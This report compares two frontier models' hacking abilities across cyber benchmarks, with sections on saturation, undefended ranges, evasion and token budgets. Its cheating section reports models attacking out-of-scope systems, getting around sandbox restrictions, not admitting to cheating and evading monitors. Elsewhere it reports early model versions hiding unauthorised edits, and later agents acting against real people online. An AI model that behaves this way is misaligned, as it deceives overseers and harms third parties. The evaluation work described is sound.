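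The objection is reasonable for METR's tasks. Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% reliability was under four hours, according to another comment in the same post, which is well within the range those tasks can measure. But the objection doesn't work for the institute's suite, where the requirement was already 80% and the models hardly ever failed on the longest tasks. A stricter requirement can't reveal a difference between two models on tasks that both solve every time. Only harder or longer tasks can, and the institute was still building those in May.

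## Do other tests also find the two models equal?

Testers outside the institute also found the two models about equal on capture-the-flag tasks. But they found Mythos Preview well ahead in exploit development, which means turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Nobody has published a fair comparison of how well the two models find such weaknesses.

Commentators in May often treated finding weaknesses and exploiting them as one skill. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) took the institute's result to mean that the two models were equally good at finding weaknesses. A day later, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at both finding bugs and writing exploits. But most of the institute's tasks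 require a model to find a weakness and exploit it in the same attempt, so equal scores can't show that the models are equal at either skill alone.

### One index from about fifteen benchmarks

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can rank models tested on different benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, and only one is explicitly about defence. Of those still hard enough to separate the best models, none measures how well models find weaknesses in source code.

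Epoch AI then compared each model with the trend in the index since early 2025:

| | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic's partners had | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview performed very similarly to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives this as one reason people had called the models equal.

The gap between the two models is slightly smaller than the table suggests. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was three, but Mythos Preview came out 16 days earlier, so the gap is about three and a half months of ordinary progress. The intervals for the two leads overlap, and Epoch AI gives no interval for the gap itself. But Epoch AI measured both leads from the same trend line, so an error in the line would move both figures in the same direction.

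The index includes the institute's own capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, so it is not fully independent of the institute. It also depends heavily on a few tests. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's jump to the cyber ranges and three other benchmarks: ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Anthropic's SCONE-bench.

SCONE-bench tests attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in an updated version of the benchmark, but they compare it only with other Anthropic models. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are the most useful tests for comparing it directly with GPT-5.5 in exploit development.

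### Why easier tests hid the gap

Epoch AI gives a second reason why the models looked alike: many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them were nearly saturated. A formula from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helps to explain the effect. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

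p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under this formula, a more capable model has the same advantage in odds on every task, but the difference in scores depends on how hard the task is. Suppose the stronger of two invented models always has three times the odds of success:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard test | 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| Medium test | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
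| Nearly saturated test | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

A test can also be saturated below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. In CyberGym, models must crash programs using 1,507 past vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI found the descriptions of about 5% of them too vague. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview essentially at the ceiling on this test. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5.5 had saturated its own capture-the-flag test. Saturation is a widespread problem, according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*.

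Both models scored only around 70% on the institute's expert tasks, so saturation does not explain why they matched there. The earlier checkpoint may explain it, or the models may be equal at that kind of task.

### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested exploit development by itself. They used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find anything. It then tries to get as far as possible through five stages:

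1. Run the faulty code.
2. Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash.
3. Use the flaw to read or change memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain such attacks.
4. Reach memory outside the sandbox.
5. Take control of the program and run code of the attacker's choice.

Lee and Brumley divide these stages into 16 capabilities and check each one automatically, with V8's normal defences on. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for instance, the grading program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The number and its location change each round, so an exploit that worked once by luck fails.

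Models get three attempts at each flaw, and their best result at each stage counts. Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. In the main test, every model ran in the same software. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

| Flaws, of 41 | Mythos Preview, main test | GPT-5.5, main test | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
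| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 31 |
| Gained memory access inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 20 |
| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Average cost of an attempt | $204 | $51 | $10 |

This gap is very unlikely to be luck. Mythos Preview also solved the one flaw that GPT-5.5 solved in Codex, so Mythos Preview solved 17 flaws that GPT-5.5 didn't, and GPT-5.5 solved none that Mythos Preview didn't. If the models were equally good, 17 flaws that only one model solved would all be solved by the same model about one time in 65,000 (own calculation).

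The benchmark's public leaderboard has slightly higher counts, 21 flaws for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5. Cheng and colleagues explain that the 21 combines results from the main test and a second one, in which the software sends reminders to a model that gets stuck or stops early. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview reached an average of 9.90 of the 16 capabilities and GPT-5.5 reached 5.51.

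Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, wrote that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox for about half of the flaws, but the paper reports that it did so for at most two. GPT-5.5 did gain memory access *inside* the sandbox for roughly half of the flaws when it had reminders or ran in Codex. Bugcrowd sells training environments for hacking skills to AI companies, so it benefits if customers believe that these skills are improving quickly.

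The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, for two reasons. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, though Lee and Brumley verified the results. Lee and Brumley also used GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's general public service, where safety filters may have held it back. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's default filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 on a similar benchmark. The filters can't have been that strict on ExploitBench, because GPT-5.5 triggered most of the flaws.

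CAISI later avoided both problems by running ExploitBench itself and switching off the companies' filters for both models, though not the refusals the models had learned in training. Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the capabilities and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%, each give or take about one point. Mythos Preview therefore led by 16.5 points, compared with 27 on the leaderboard. The way Lee and Brumley tested GPT-5.5 may account for some of the original gap, but more than half of it remained.

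The institute has since started using ExploitBench too. In a joint assessment of another model, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) call ExploitBench a leading benchmark for exploit development.

An attempt by Mythos Preview in the main test cost about four times as much as one by GPT-5.5. On the flaw that both models solved, GPT-5.5's successful attempt cost $17.80, while Mythos Preview's typically cost $43. GPT-5.5 might have done better with four times as many attempts, but nobody tried this. Longer attempts would probably have helped less, because the weaker models often stalled with plenty of turns left.

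### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is larger and more varied, with 898 past vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch. It has two hours to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to read a hidden flag. An AI judge then checks whether the model exploited the flaw it was given. Wang and colleagues switched off the software's standard defences for the main test, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

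| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited the given flaw (of 898) | 157 | 120 |
| – in ordinary programs (of 520) | 107 | 71 |
| – in V8 (of 185) | 38 | 27 |
| – in the Linux kernel (of 193) | 12 | 22 |
| Captured the flag by any route | 226 | 210 |
| Exploited the given flaw with defences on | 45 | 21 |

Mythos Preview's lead of 37 successes is also hard to explain by chance. It exploited 66 flaws that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview did not, based on the overlaps that Wang and colleagues report. Equally good models would produce a split this uneven about twice in 10,000 comparisons (own calculation).

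But the models captured nearly the same number of flags. The difference of 16 is less than two percentage points and could easily be luck. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags without using the intended flaw, while Mythos Preview did so 69 times. In most cases Wang and colleagues describe, the model noticed a more useful flaw nearby. More rarely, it decided the given flaw was a dead end and searched for another.

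An attacker doesn't care which flaw lets them in, so the models look about equally dangerous on undefended software. But Mythos Preview would be more useful to a company that wants to know whether one particular flaw is exploitable. GPT-5.5 may have used other flaws because it is good at finding them, but it could also have remembered published ones, since the test uses old versions of software.

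With defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5.5. Its advantage was greatest in V8, at 17 successes to three, which fits the ExploitBench results. Against the kernel, however, GPT-5.5 led by 22 successes to 12 without defences and by eight to three with them. These numbers are small, but Wang and colleagues regard success against the kernel as an especially important sign of advanced skill.

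The test conditions weren't identical. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials, and Wang and colleagues write that the model had an extra file of instructions, though Cheng and colleagues, at Anthropic, write that all models had identical prompts. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only judge for Mythos Preview, while other companies' models had a second AI judge, and people settled disagreements between the two.

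The difference in judging probably mattered little. Experts checked a sample and found that Claude Code had wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that had used a different flaw. At that rate, Mythos Preview would have received about five successes too many (own calculation), far fewer than its lead of 37.

A time limit can also favour a model that runs on faster servers, but GPT-5.5 averaged more calls per task than Mythos Preview (375 to 289), so it didn't lose because it had too few calls. Wang and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview with a six-hour limit, and it kept solving new tasks well after the first two hours. They did not test GPT-5.5 with the six-hour limit.

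### The US centre's results

CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before its release. According to OpenAI, the model did better than earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. CAISI's experts, who also tested it by hand, saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model. This judgement doesn't compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview.

CAISI compared the two models directly in its July report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. GPT-5.5's slight lead of 4.9 points is within the margin of error, which is about ±7.6 points if the results are independent (own calculation), so this is a tie. The institute's expert tasks had produced almost the same result in April.

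For its July report, CAISI tested both skills with the filters off. The models tied on capture-the-flag tasks, but Mythos Preview led by 16.5 points on ExploitBench. CAISI lists the model only as "Mythos Preview", but if it had the partners' version, the earlier checkpoint can't fully explain why the institute found the models equal. The two kinds of test may require different abilities. Capture-the-flag tasks are designed to have a solution, while ExploitBench requires the kind of attack that V8's defences were designed to stop.

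OpenAI's tests point to the same weakness in GPT-5.5. The company had the model search widely used, well-defended software for flaws over several days. GPT-5.5 found credible leads and in some cases gained limited control over memory, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI wrote that the main obstacle was "exploit development judgment" rather than the breadth of the search. GPT-5.5 had trouble deciding which leads were worth pursuing and turning crashes into something an attacker could control.

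### CyScenarioBench

The security firm Irregular tests longer attacks with *CyScenarioBench*, in which a model has to coordinate many steps, choose between branches, respect constraints and recover when the system isn't in the state it expected. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 26%, both far above GPT-5.4's 9%.

This looks like another tie, but the models may not have faced the same tasks. Epoch AI wrote in June that Irregular had confirmed the companies' scores were comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* later stated in a footnote that each company's scores come from "unique tasks". The footnote accompanies results for newer models, so the tasks may have changed after June. If they already differed in the spring, one company's easier tasks could have produced the whole 3.2-point gap or made a larger gap look smaller.

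Even if both models had been given identical tasks, the gap would be small for a test of this size. GPT-5.5's score comes from only 11 challenges, seven of which it solved at least once.

### XBOW: better per token, not always per dollar

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, in which software attacks a customer's website with permission to show where it is vulnerable. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how the firm tested Mythos Preview on web applications with known weaknesses. To pass, a model must both find a weakness and prove that it can exploit it, within 80 actions such as running a script.

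Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer weaknesses than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller when XBOW counted actions. The amount of work in one action can vary, so XBOW also compared the models by how much text they produced, and Mythos Preview was more precise than any other model on that measure.

The result changed again when XBOW compared estimated costs. Anthropic had said Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as its Opus models. At that price, Mythos Preview was not the best value on XBOW's benchmarks. Ziegler describes the choice as paying for Mythos Preview "for a bit" or using GPT-5.5 for as long as the task needs, and thinks GPT-5.5 is often the better option.

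XBOW has a commercial interest in some of these conclusions. Its product combines several companies' models with its own tools, and Ziegler argues that a model needs such tools and that customers shouldn't rely on one model. XBOW had early access to both models (XBOW, 2026), so it has less obvious reason to favour either developer. But its benchmark is private, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details with the firm.

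XBOW may also have tested an older version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic invited the firm to assess the model about two months before the 12 May post, and the partners received their version after that invitation.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Most of the evidence on finding vulnerabilities comes from real use, where conditions are hard to compare. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview.

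Several partners praised the model:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite human researchers, though it found no new classes of weakness.
- Amazon's cloud business said it did better than earlier models and helped to strengthen some of its best-tested code.
- Cloudflare, which protects websites, reported that it could chain several minor bugs into a serious attack.
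- The security firm Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it included OpenAI's models in that praise.

These companies received free use of the model, so they aren't neutral. The rise in recorded vulnerabilities could also reflect more searching rather than a better model, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE says that even some small, downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

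The open-source program curl, which transfers data over the internet, was a harder test because its developers had already searched it thoroughly. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from someone who had scanned 178,000 lines of its code with Mythos Preview. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug.

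The report described about 20 further bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but he acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that Mythos might do better on other code.

One scan could not show how much Mythos Preview might find with more attempts. In October, Stenberg announced fixes for 22 more curl vulnerabilities, one serious enough to bring the next release forward (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). Mythos Preview had missed at least one of these, unless all 22 were in code written after the scan.

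Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably in judging which ones are real and serious. Its skill at exploits helps with this, since a working exploit proves that a weakness is real. This is plausible, but it compares Mythos Preview with earlier models, not with GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's closest test, Mythos Preview found a way to crash the target 76.7% of the time, against 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, but Epoch AI gives no score for GPT-5.5. A fair comparison would give both models the same code and the same budget, and have people check every finding.

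### The comparison by skill

The table combines these results with the institute's. Scores are for Mythos Preview first and GPT-5.5 second.

| Skill | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Institute's expert tasks, 68.6% and 71.4%; CTF-Archive, 65.6% and 70.5% | Tie |
| Exploiting a given flaw in V8, defences on | ExploitBench as run by CAISI, 57.2% and 40.7%; ExploitGym, 17 and 3 successes | Mythos Preview leads |
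| Exploiting a given flaw in ordinary programs | ExploitGym, 107 and 71 successes without defences, 25 and 10 with them | Mythos Preview leads |
| Exploiting a given flaw in the Linux kernel | ExploitGym, 12 and 22 successes without defences, 3 and 8 with them | GPT-5.5 ahead, on small numbers |
| Running code by any route, defences off | ExploitGym, 226 and 210 flags | Tie |
| Long attacks with many steps | The Last Ones, 6 and 3 of 10 runs; CyScenarioBench, 29.2% and 26% | Mythos Preview probably ahead, but few runs and possibly different tasks |
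| Finding and proving weaknesses in websites | XBOW's private benchmark | Mythos Preview leads per token; GPT-5.5 is often better value |
| Finding weaknesses in source code | Partner reports, recorded vulnerabilities, curl | No fair comparison |

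## What do the tests leave out, and could that hide a difference?

The institute's cyber ranges have no defenders, so GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview probably look stronger there than they would against a well-defended company. Its token limits make them look weaker, because both models were still improving when their tokens ran out. Either the missing defences or the token limits could also hide a difference between the two. The missing defences are the bigger problem for the comparison, since nobody has published scores for both models on avoiding detection. Cheating in the tests probably had little effect on how closely the models matched in April.

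### Networks without defenders

A well-defended company uses software to monitor its computers for suspicious activity and staff to respond to alerts. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have neither. They also don't penalize a model for actions that would set off alerts in a real network, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in April. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. OpenAI repeats this caveat for GPT-5.5, whose result is evidence only about networks with little monitoring and slow responses.

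Defenders could make attacks much less successful. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time in undefended simulated networks, but only between 0% and 55% of the time when AI agents defended the same kinds of network. The strongest attacker in that study was Claude Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged about 22, so they might do better against defenders, but defenders would probably still matter.

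Because the institute's ranges are undefended, they can also give equal scores to a noisy model, which takes many actions, and a quiet one, which takes few. For example, two hypothetical models might each complete 30% of their runs, one with 50 actions per run and the other with 200. If a defender had a 0.5% chance of noticing each action and ended the attack on noticing one, the quiet model would stay unnoticed 78% of the time and the noisy one 37%. Their success rates would then fall to about 23% and 11%.

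The tests could also exaggerate a difference. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed more runs than GPT-5.5 in May, but if those extra runs depended on easily detected methods, a defender might eliminate that lead.

### How well does GPT-5.5 avoid detection?

GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own cyber range. One scenario tests evasion directly. The model has to break into a machine, find the network's detection rules there and use them to stay unnoticed. If it trips too many defences at once, the system temporarily locks it out. GPT-5.5 passed this scenario, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex failed. GPT-5.5 also passed a scenario about getting past a firewall. The only one it failed involves forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic.

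These passes are weaker evidence than they look, because a model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model that succeeds on only 5% of tries would pass more than half the time. In a real network, an intruder caught on the first try may not get another chance.

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's high pass rate to its persistence. In an undefended network, trying again only uses more tokens, but if someone is monitoring the network, each further attempt is another chance to get caught.

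Irregular also tested GPT-5.5 on evasion, and OpenAI reports average success rates for three kinds of short challenge:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.5's average success |
|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 98% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 92% |
| Evasion | 54% |

GPT-5.5 solved every challenge at least once, so it can evade defences, but not reliably. The three sets may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to detection. Still, Irregular concluded from its tests as a whole that the model's weak operational security (its ability to avoid giving itself away) would limit what it could do in real attacks.

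*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 in eight simulated company networks with 156 internal computers in total. Four of the networks require the attacker to evade defences such as antivirus software. In some, an AI defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks on average, about twice as many as the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.7. With concrete hints about the weaknesses, it completed 46.3%.

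Those averages mix defended and undefended networks, so they don't show how much the defences hindered GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues' observations of the runs are more informative. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, the models could change the file and get back in. But they also kept triggering honeypots, which are decoys meant to expose intruders, and they left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues describe all six tested models together, so GPT-5.5 may have triggered fewer honeypots and warnings than the others.

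### Is there a comparable figure for Mythos Preview?

No counterpart to the 54% has been published for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's list of what outside partners tested on an early snapshot covers cyber ranges, capture-the-flag challenges and sandbox escapes. Mythos Preview was very good at escaping through known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox. Escaping a sandbox is a different skill from staying unnoticed, though, because a model can set off alarms as it escapes.

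Anthropic also describes a few incidents in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid the evidence. In one, the model kept its unauthorised edits out of a file's change history. The model therefore had some ability to hide its actions, but there are too few incidents to estimate how often it would succeed.

CyScenarioBench is the nearest thing to a side-by-side test with defences. According to Irregular, its simulated networks include security controls and monitoring tools that respond to what the attacker does, and a model has to move between machines without alerting them. Epoch AI lists similar scores for the two models. If one were far worse at evasion, the gap might have been larger. But a total score doesn't show how many runs failed because the model was detected, and the two models may have faced different tasks.

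In one test, ExploitGym, turning on defences made a difference between the models clearer, though these defences were standard software protections rather than monitoring. With them on, Mythos Preview repeated 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 repeated 18%. Mythos Preview may not have the same advantage against a defender who is watching for attacks, because hiding an attack is a different problem from building one that gets past software protections. Still, the result shows that a small gap on an unprotected target can be proportionally larger on a protected one.

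In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that undefended environments would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it planned ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks. In May it said it was adding active defences, but its July post on open-weight models still described its ranges as lacking them. None of the post titles on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 announced results from a defended range.

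### Starting inside the network

Both ranges begin after the attacker has got in, so they skip a stage at which the models might well fail. Liu and colleagues tested that stage separately, using 15 real web applications with 110 known vulnerabilities. Given only the application's address, GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the vulnerabilities on average. When Liu and colleagues also told it where the vulnerable pages were and what type of flaw to look for, the figure rose to 33.0%.

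Much of the difficulty was finding the right page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. A model that is good at spreading through a network may therefore never reach the point where it can do so.

The tests leave out the break-in, which might hide a lead for Mythos Preview, since it did better per token than GPT-5.5 on XBOW's website attacks. But many intruders get in by tricking an employee instead of attacking a website. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, but the two published scores don't show that skill separately.

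### What a fixed token budget can hide

The limit of 100 million tokens per range attempt makes both models look weaker than they are. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, argues that a model's ability is a curve showing how performance rises with more tokens, rather than a single score. Both models' performance on the ranges was still rising when the tests stopped, so their scores are only lower bounds.

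For the best recent models, raising the token limit on capture-the-flag tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated time horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

A token limit cuts off long tasks first. AISI compared the time a human needs for a task with the smallest number of tokens any model had used to solve it, across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 programming tasks from METR. The relationship was roughly

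tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person five times as long therefore needs about three to five times as many tokens. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model the institute tested had completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. By the same rule, an attack that takes an expert 100 hours would need at least 90 to 150 million (own calculation), close to or above the institute's limit. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but a failure on such a range might mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

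A fixed budget affects the comparison if one model makes better use of extra tokens than the other. Here are two invented models. Each time the budget doubles, A gains five percentage points and B gains eight:

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 20% | 14% |
| 100 million | 30% | 30% |
| 400 million | 40% | 46% |

A and B tie when tested at 100 million tokens, but A leads with a smaller budget and B leads with a larger one. Each result is correct but describes only one point on the curves.

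It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differ in how well they use a large token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with Irregular, found that some models use a large budget better than others, even when the software around them is of the same type. Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones, but that doesn't help much here because these two came out 16 days apart. AISI's published results for them on The Last Ones also stop at 100 million tokens, so they don't show how the models compare on larger budgets.

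In one known case, a low token limit created a gap between the models. GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview on the institute's six longest capture-the-flag tasks only because it was capped at 2.5 million tokens, and it caught up when allowed more. It had the skill but needed more tokens to use it.

The same token budget also costs more with some models than with others. Irregular has proposed comparing models by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The AI Security Institute reports that a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At five times the Opus price, a Mythos Preview run would cost about $425. A GPT-5.5 run, at a fifth to a quarter of the Mythos Preview price per token, would cost about $85 to $106.

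| The Last Ones | Complete runs | Rough cost per complete run (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | $1,400 |
| GPT-5.5, 30 April | 2 of 10 | $425 to $530 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | $710 |
| GPT-5.5, 13 May | 3 of 10 | $280 to $350 |

These estimates assume that every run uses its whole budget and that both models use the same mix of cheap and expensive tokens. The counts are also so small that luck could change the figures a lot. Still, an attacker who can retry unnoticed might complete more attacks per dollar with GPT-5.5 than with Mythos Preview, even the newer checkpoint. In a defended network, the attacker might not get enough tries for the lower price to matter.

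### Cheating

A model can also raise its score by breaking the rules of the test. In July 2026, the institute published a study of how often this happens, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The study defines cheating as any out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that serves as a shortcut to the goal. Common examples are searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that aren't part of the exercise. The institute did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

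A language model read the runs and flagged attempts to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, it flagged 11.4% of GPT-5.5's runs (54 of 475) and 7.8% of Mythos Preview's (37 of 475). Five runs of each of the 95 tasks in the April suite would also total 475, so the study may have used the same runs as the April scores, though the institute doesn't say so.

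The models differ by 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of about ±3.7 if the runs are independent (own calculation). Runs on the same task probably resemble each other, so the true margin is probably wider. GPT-5.5 may well be more inclined to cheat, but these figures don't establish it. Across the five models in the study, AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and it attributes the differences largely to how each company trains its models.

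An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it works and nobody notices. The institute says its staff manually review the transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results include successful cheating.

It also admits that this is not a guarantee. The automated monitor may miss cases, so the percentages are lower bounds. Asking the models about cheating doesn't help much, since they didn't reliably admit to it and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The institute can often catch cheating by combining manual review with tools such as the monitor, but it expects these methods to work less well as models improve.

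Reviewers may also have had less evidence when they checked GPT-5.5 for cheating, which could bias the comparison. The institute did not have full access to GPT-5.5's reasoning, whereas it could quote Mythos Preview's raw reasoning in the study. Reviewers could still see GPT-5.5's actions, which are better evidence than reasoning, which often leaves out the cheating.

The two models would probably still have matched in April, even on a worst-case estimate of missed cheating. On the 21 expert tasks, GPT-5.5 had 75 successes in 105 attempts and Mythos Preview had 72. The estimate assumes that the models cheated as often on these tasks as on the others, that every flagged attempt produced a success, and that reviewers missed them all. About 12 of GPT-5.5's successes and eight of Mythos Preview's would then be false, leaving 63 and 64 (own calculation). The result would change if one model cheated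 much more on the hardest tasks, or if the monitor missed far more cheating by one model than by the other.

In August, the AI Security Institute reported more serious behaviour by later models. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking test, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. So although OpenAI's three models cheated more often than Anthropic's two in the July study, Mythos Preview's lower rate doesn't show that Anthropic's models in general follow the rules.

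Some of this behaviour inflates a test score without making the model more dangerous. Looking up a published solution, for example, doesn't help a model attack a new target. But a model that gets into a system outside the exercise has still shown that it can break into a system, and a real attacker wouldn't have to follow the test's rules. If reviewers reject such a run, the score may understate what the model could do for an attacker. GPT-5.5's violations were more often of this kind, according to The Decoder. It reports that the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models mostly got around the restrictions of their sandbox.

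## Why did a second developer reach this level within weeks?

OpenAI probably reached this level so soon because its models were close to Anthropic's in general ability and because it was already finishing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Much of the hacking skill seems to have come from general progress, though OpenAI had also trained an earlier model directly on security work. OpenAI was probably about five weeks behind in development.

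### A by-product of general progress

According to The Decoder, the institute explains hacking skill as a by-product of general gains in reasoning, programming and working unaided for long periods. If so, models from different companies with similar general ability should reach similar hacking skill at about the same time, without the companies copying each other.

Anthropic gives the same account of Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the company did not explicitly train the model in these skills and that they emerged from improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, because repairing a flaw and attacking it both require understanding how the program goes wrong.

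The institute's view adds little independent support. Its tests measure what a model can do, not how the model learned to do it. The institute also names the same three causes that Carlini and colleagues had named three weeks earlier, so it may have accepted Anthropic's account.

OpenAI's account is different. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026) described the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". GPT-5.5 came out eleven weeks later. The training section of its system card mentions only general data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it kept the security training, but it had little reason to drop it.

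How much did the direct training help? OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor on hacking exercises and on more general tests:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag test | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.4% | 56.8% |

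Hacking scores improved by about 10 points, less than command-line work (13) or desktop use (26). If security training had been the main cause, hacking should have improved much more than everything else. The results fit the by-product explanation only loosely, because 10 points on one test may be harder to gain than 20 on another, and capture-the-flag tasks only partly test the skill that OpenAI said it had trained.

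### Did Anthropic train for hacking after all?

Beren (2026), a blogger, suspects in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview on attacks, using reinforcement learning. Hacking suits this method well because free software to practise on is plentiful online, and a computer can check whether an attack worked far more easily than it can invent one. Anthropic had also been testing its models' hacking skills for years as part of its safety work, and could have turned those tests into training exercises.

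As evidence, Beren points to the uneven gains, which were huge in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. The jump in exploit development was abrupt. According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

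But general progress can also produce a jump like this, because an attack fails if any step fails. If an attack takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 4% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack about 55% of the time (own calculation). Anthropic also found that nearly every successful run in its later Firefox benchmark relied on the same two flaws, so learning to exploit those two would make a model look much better.

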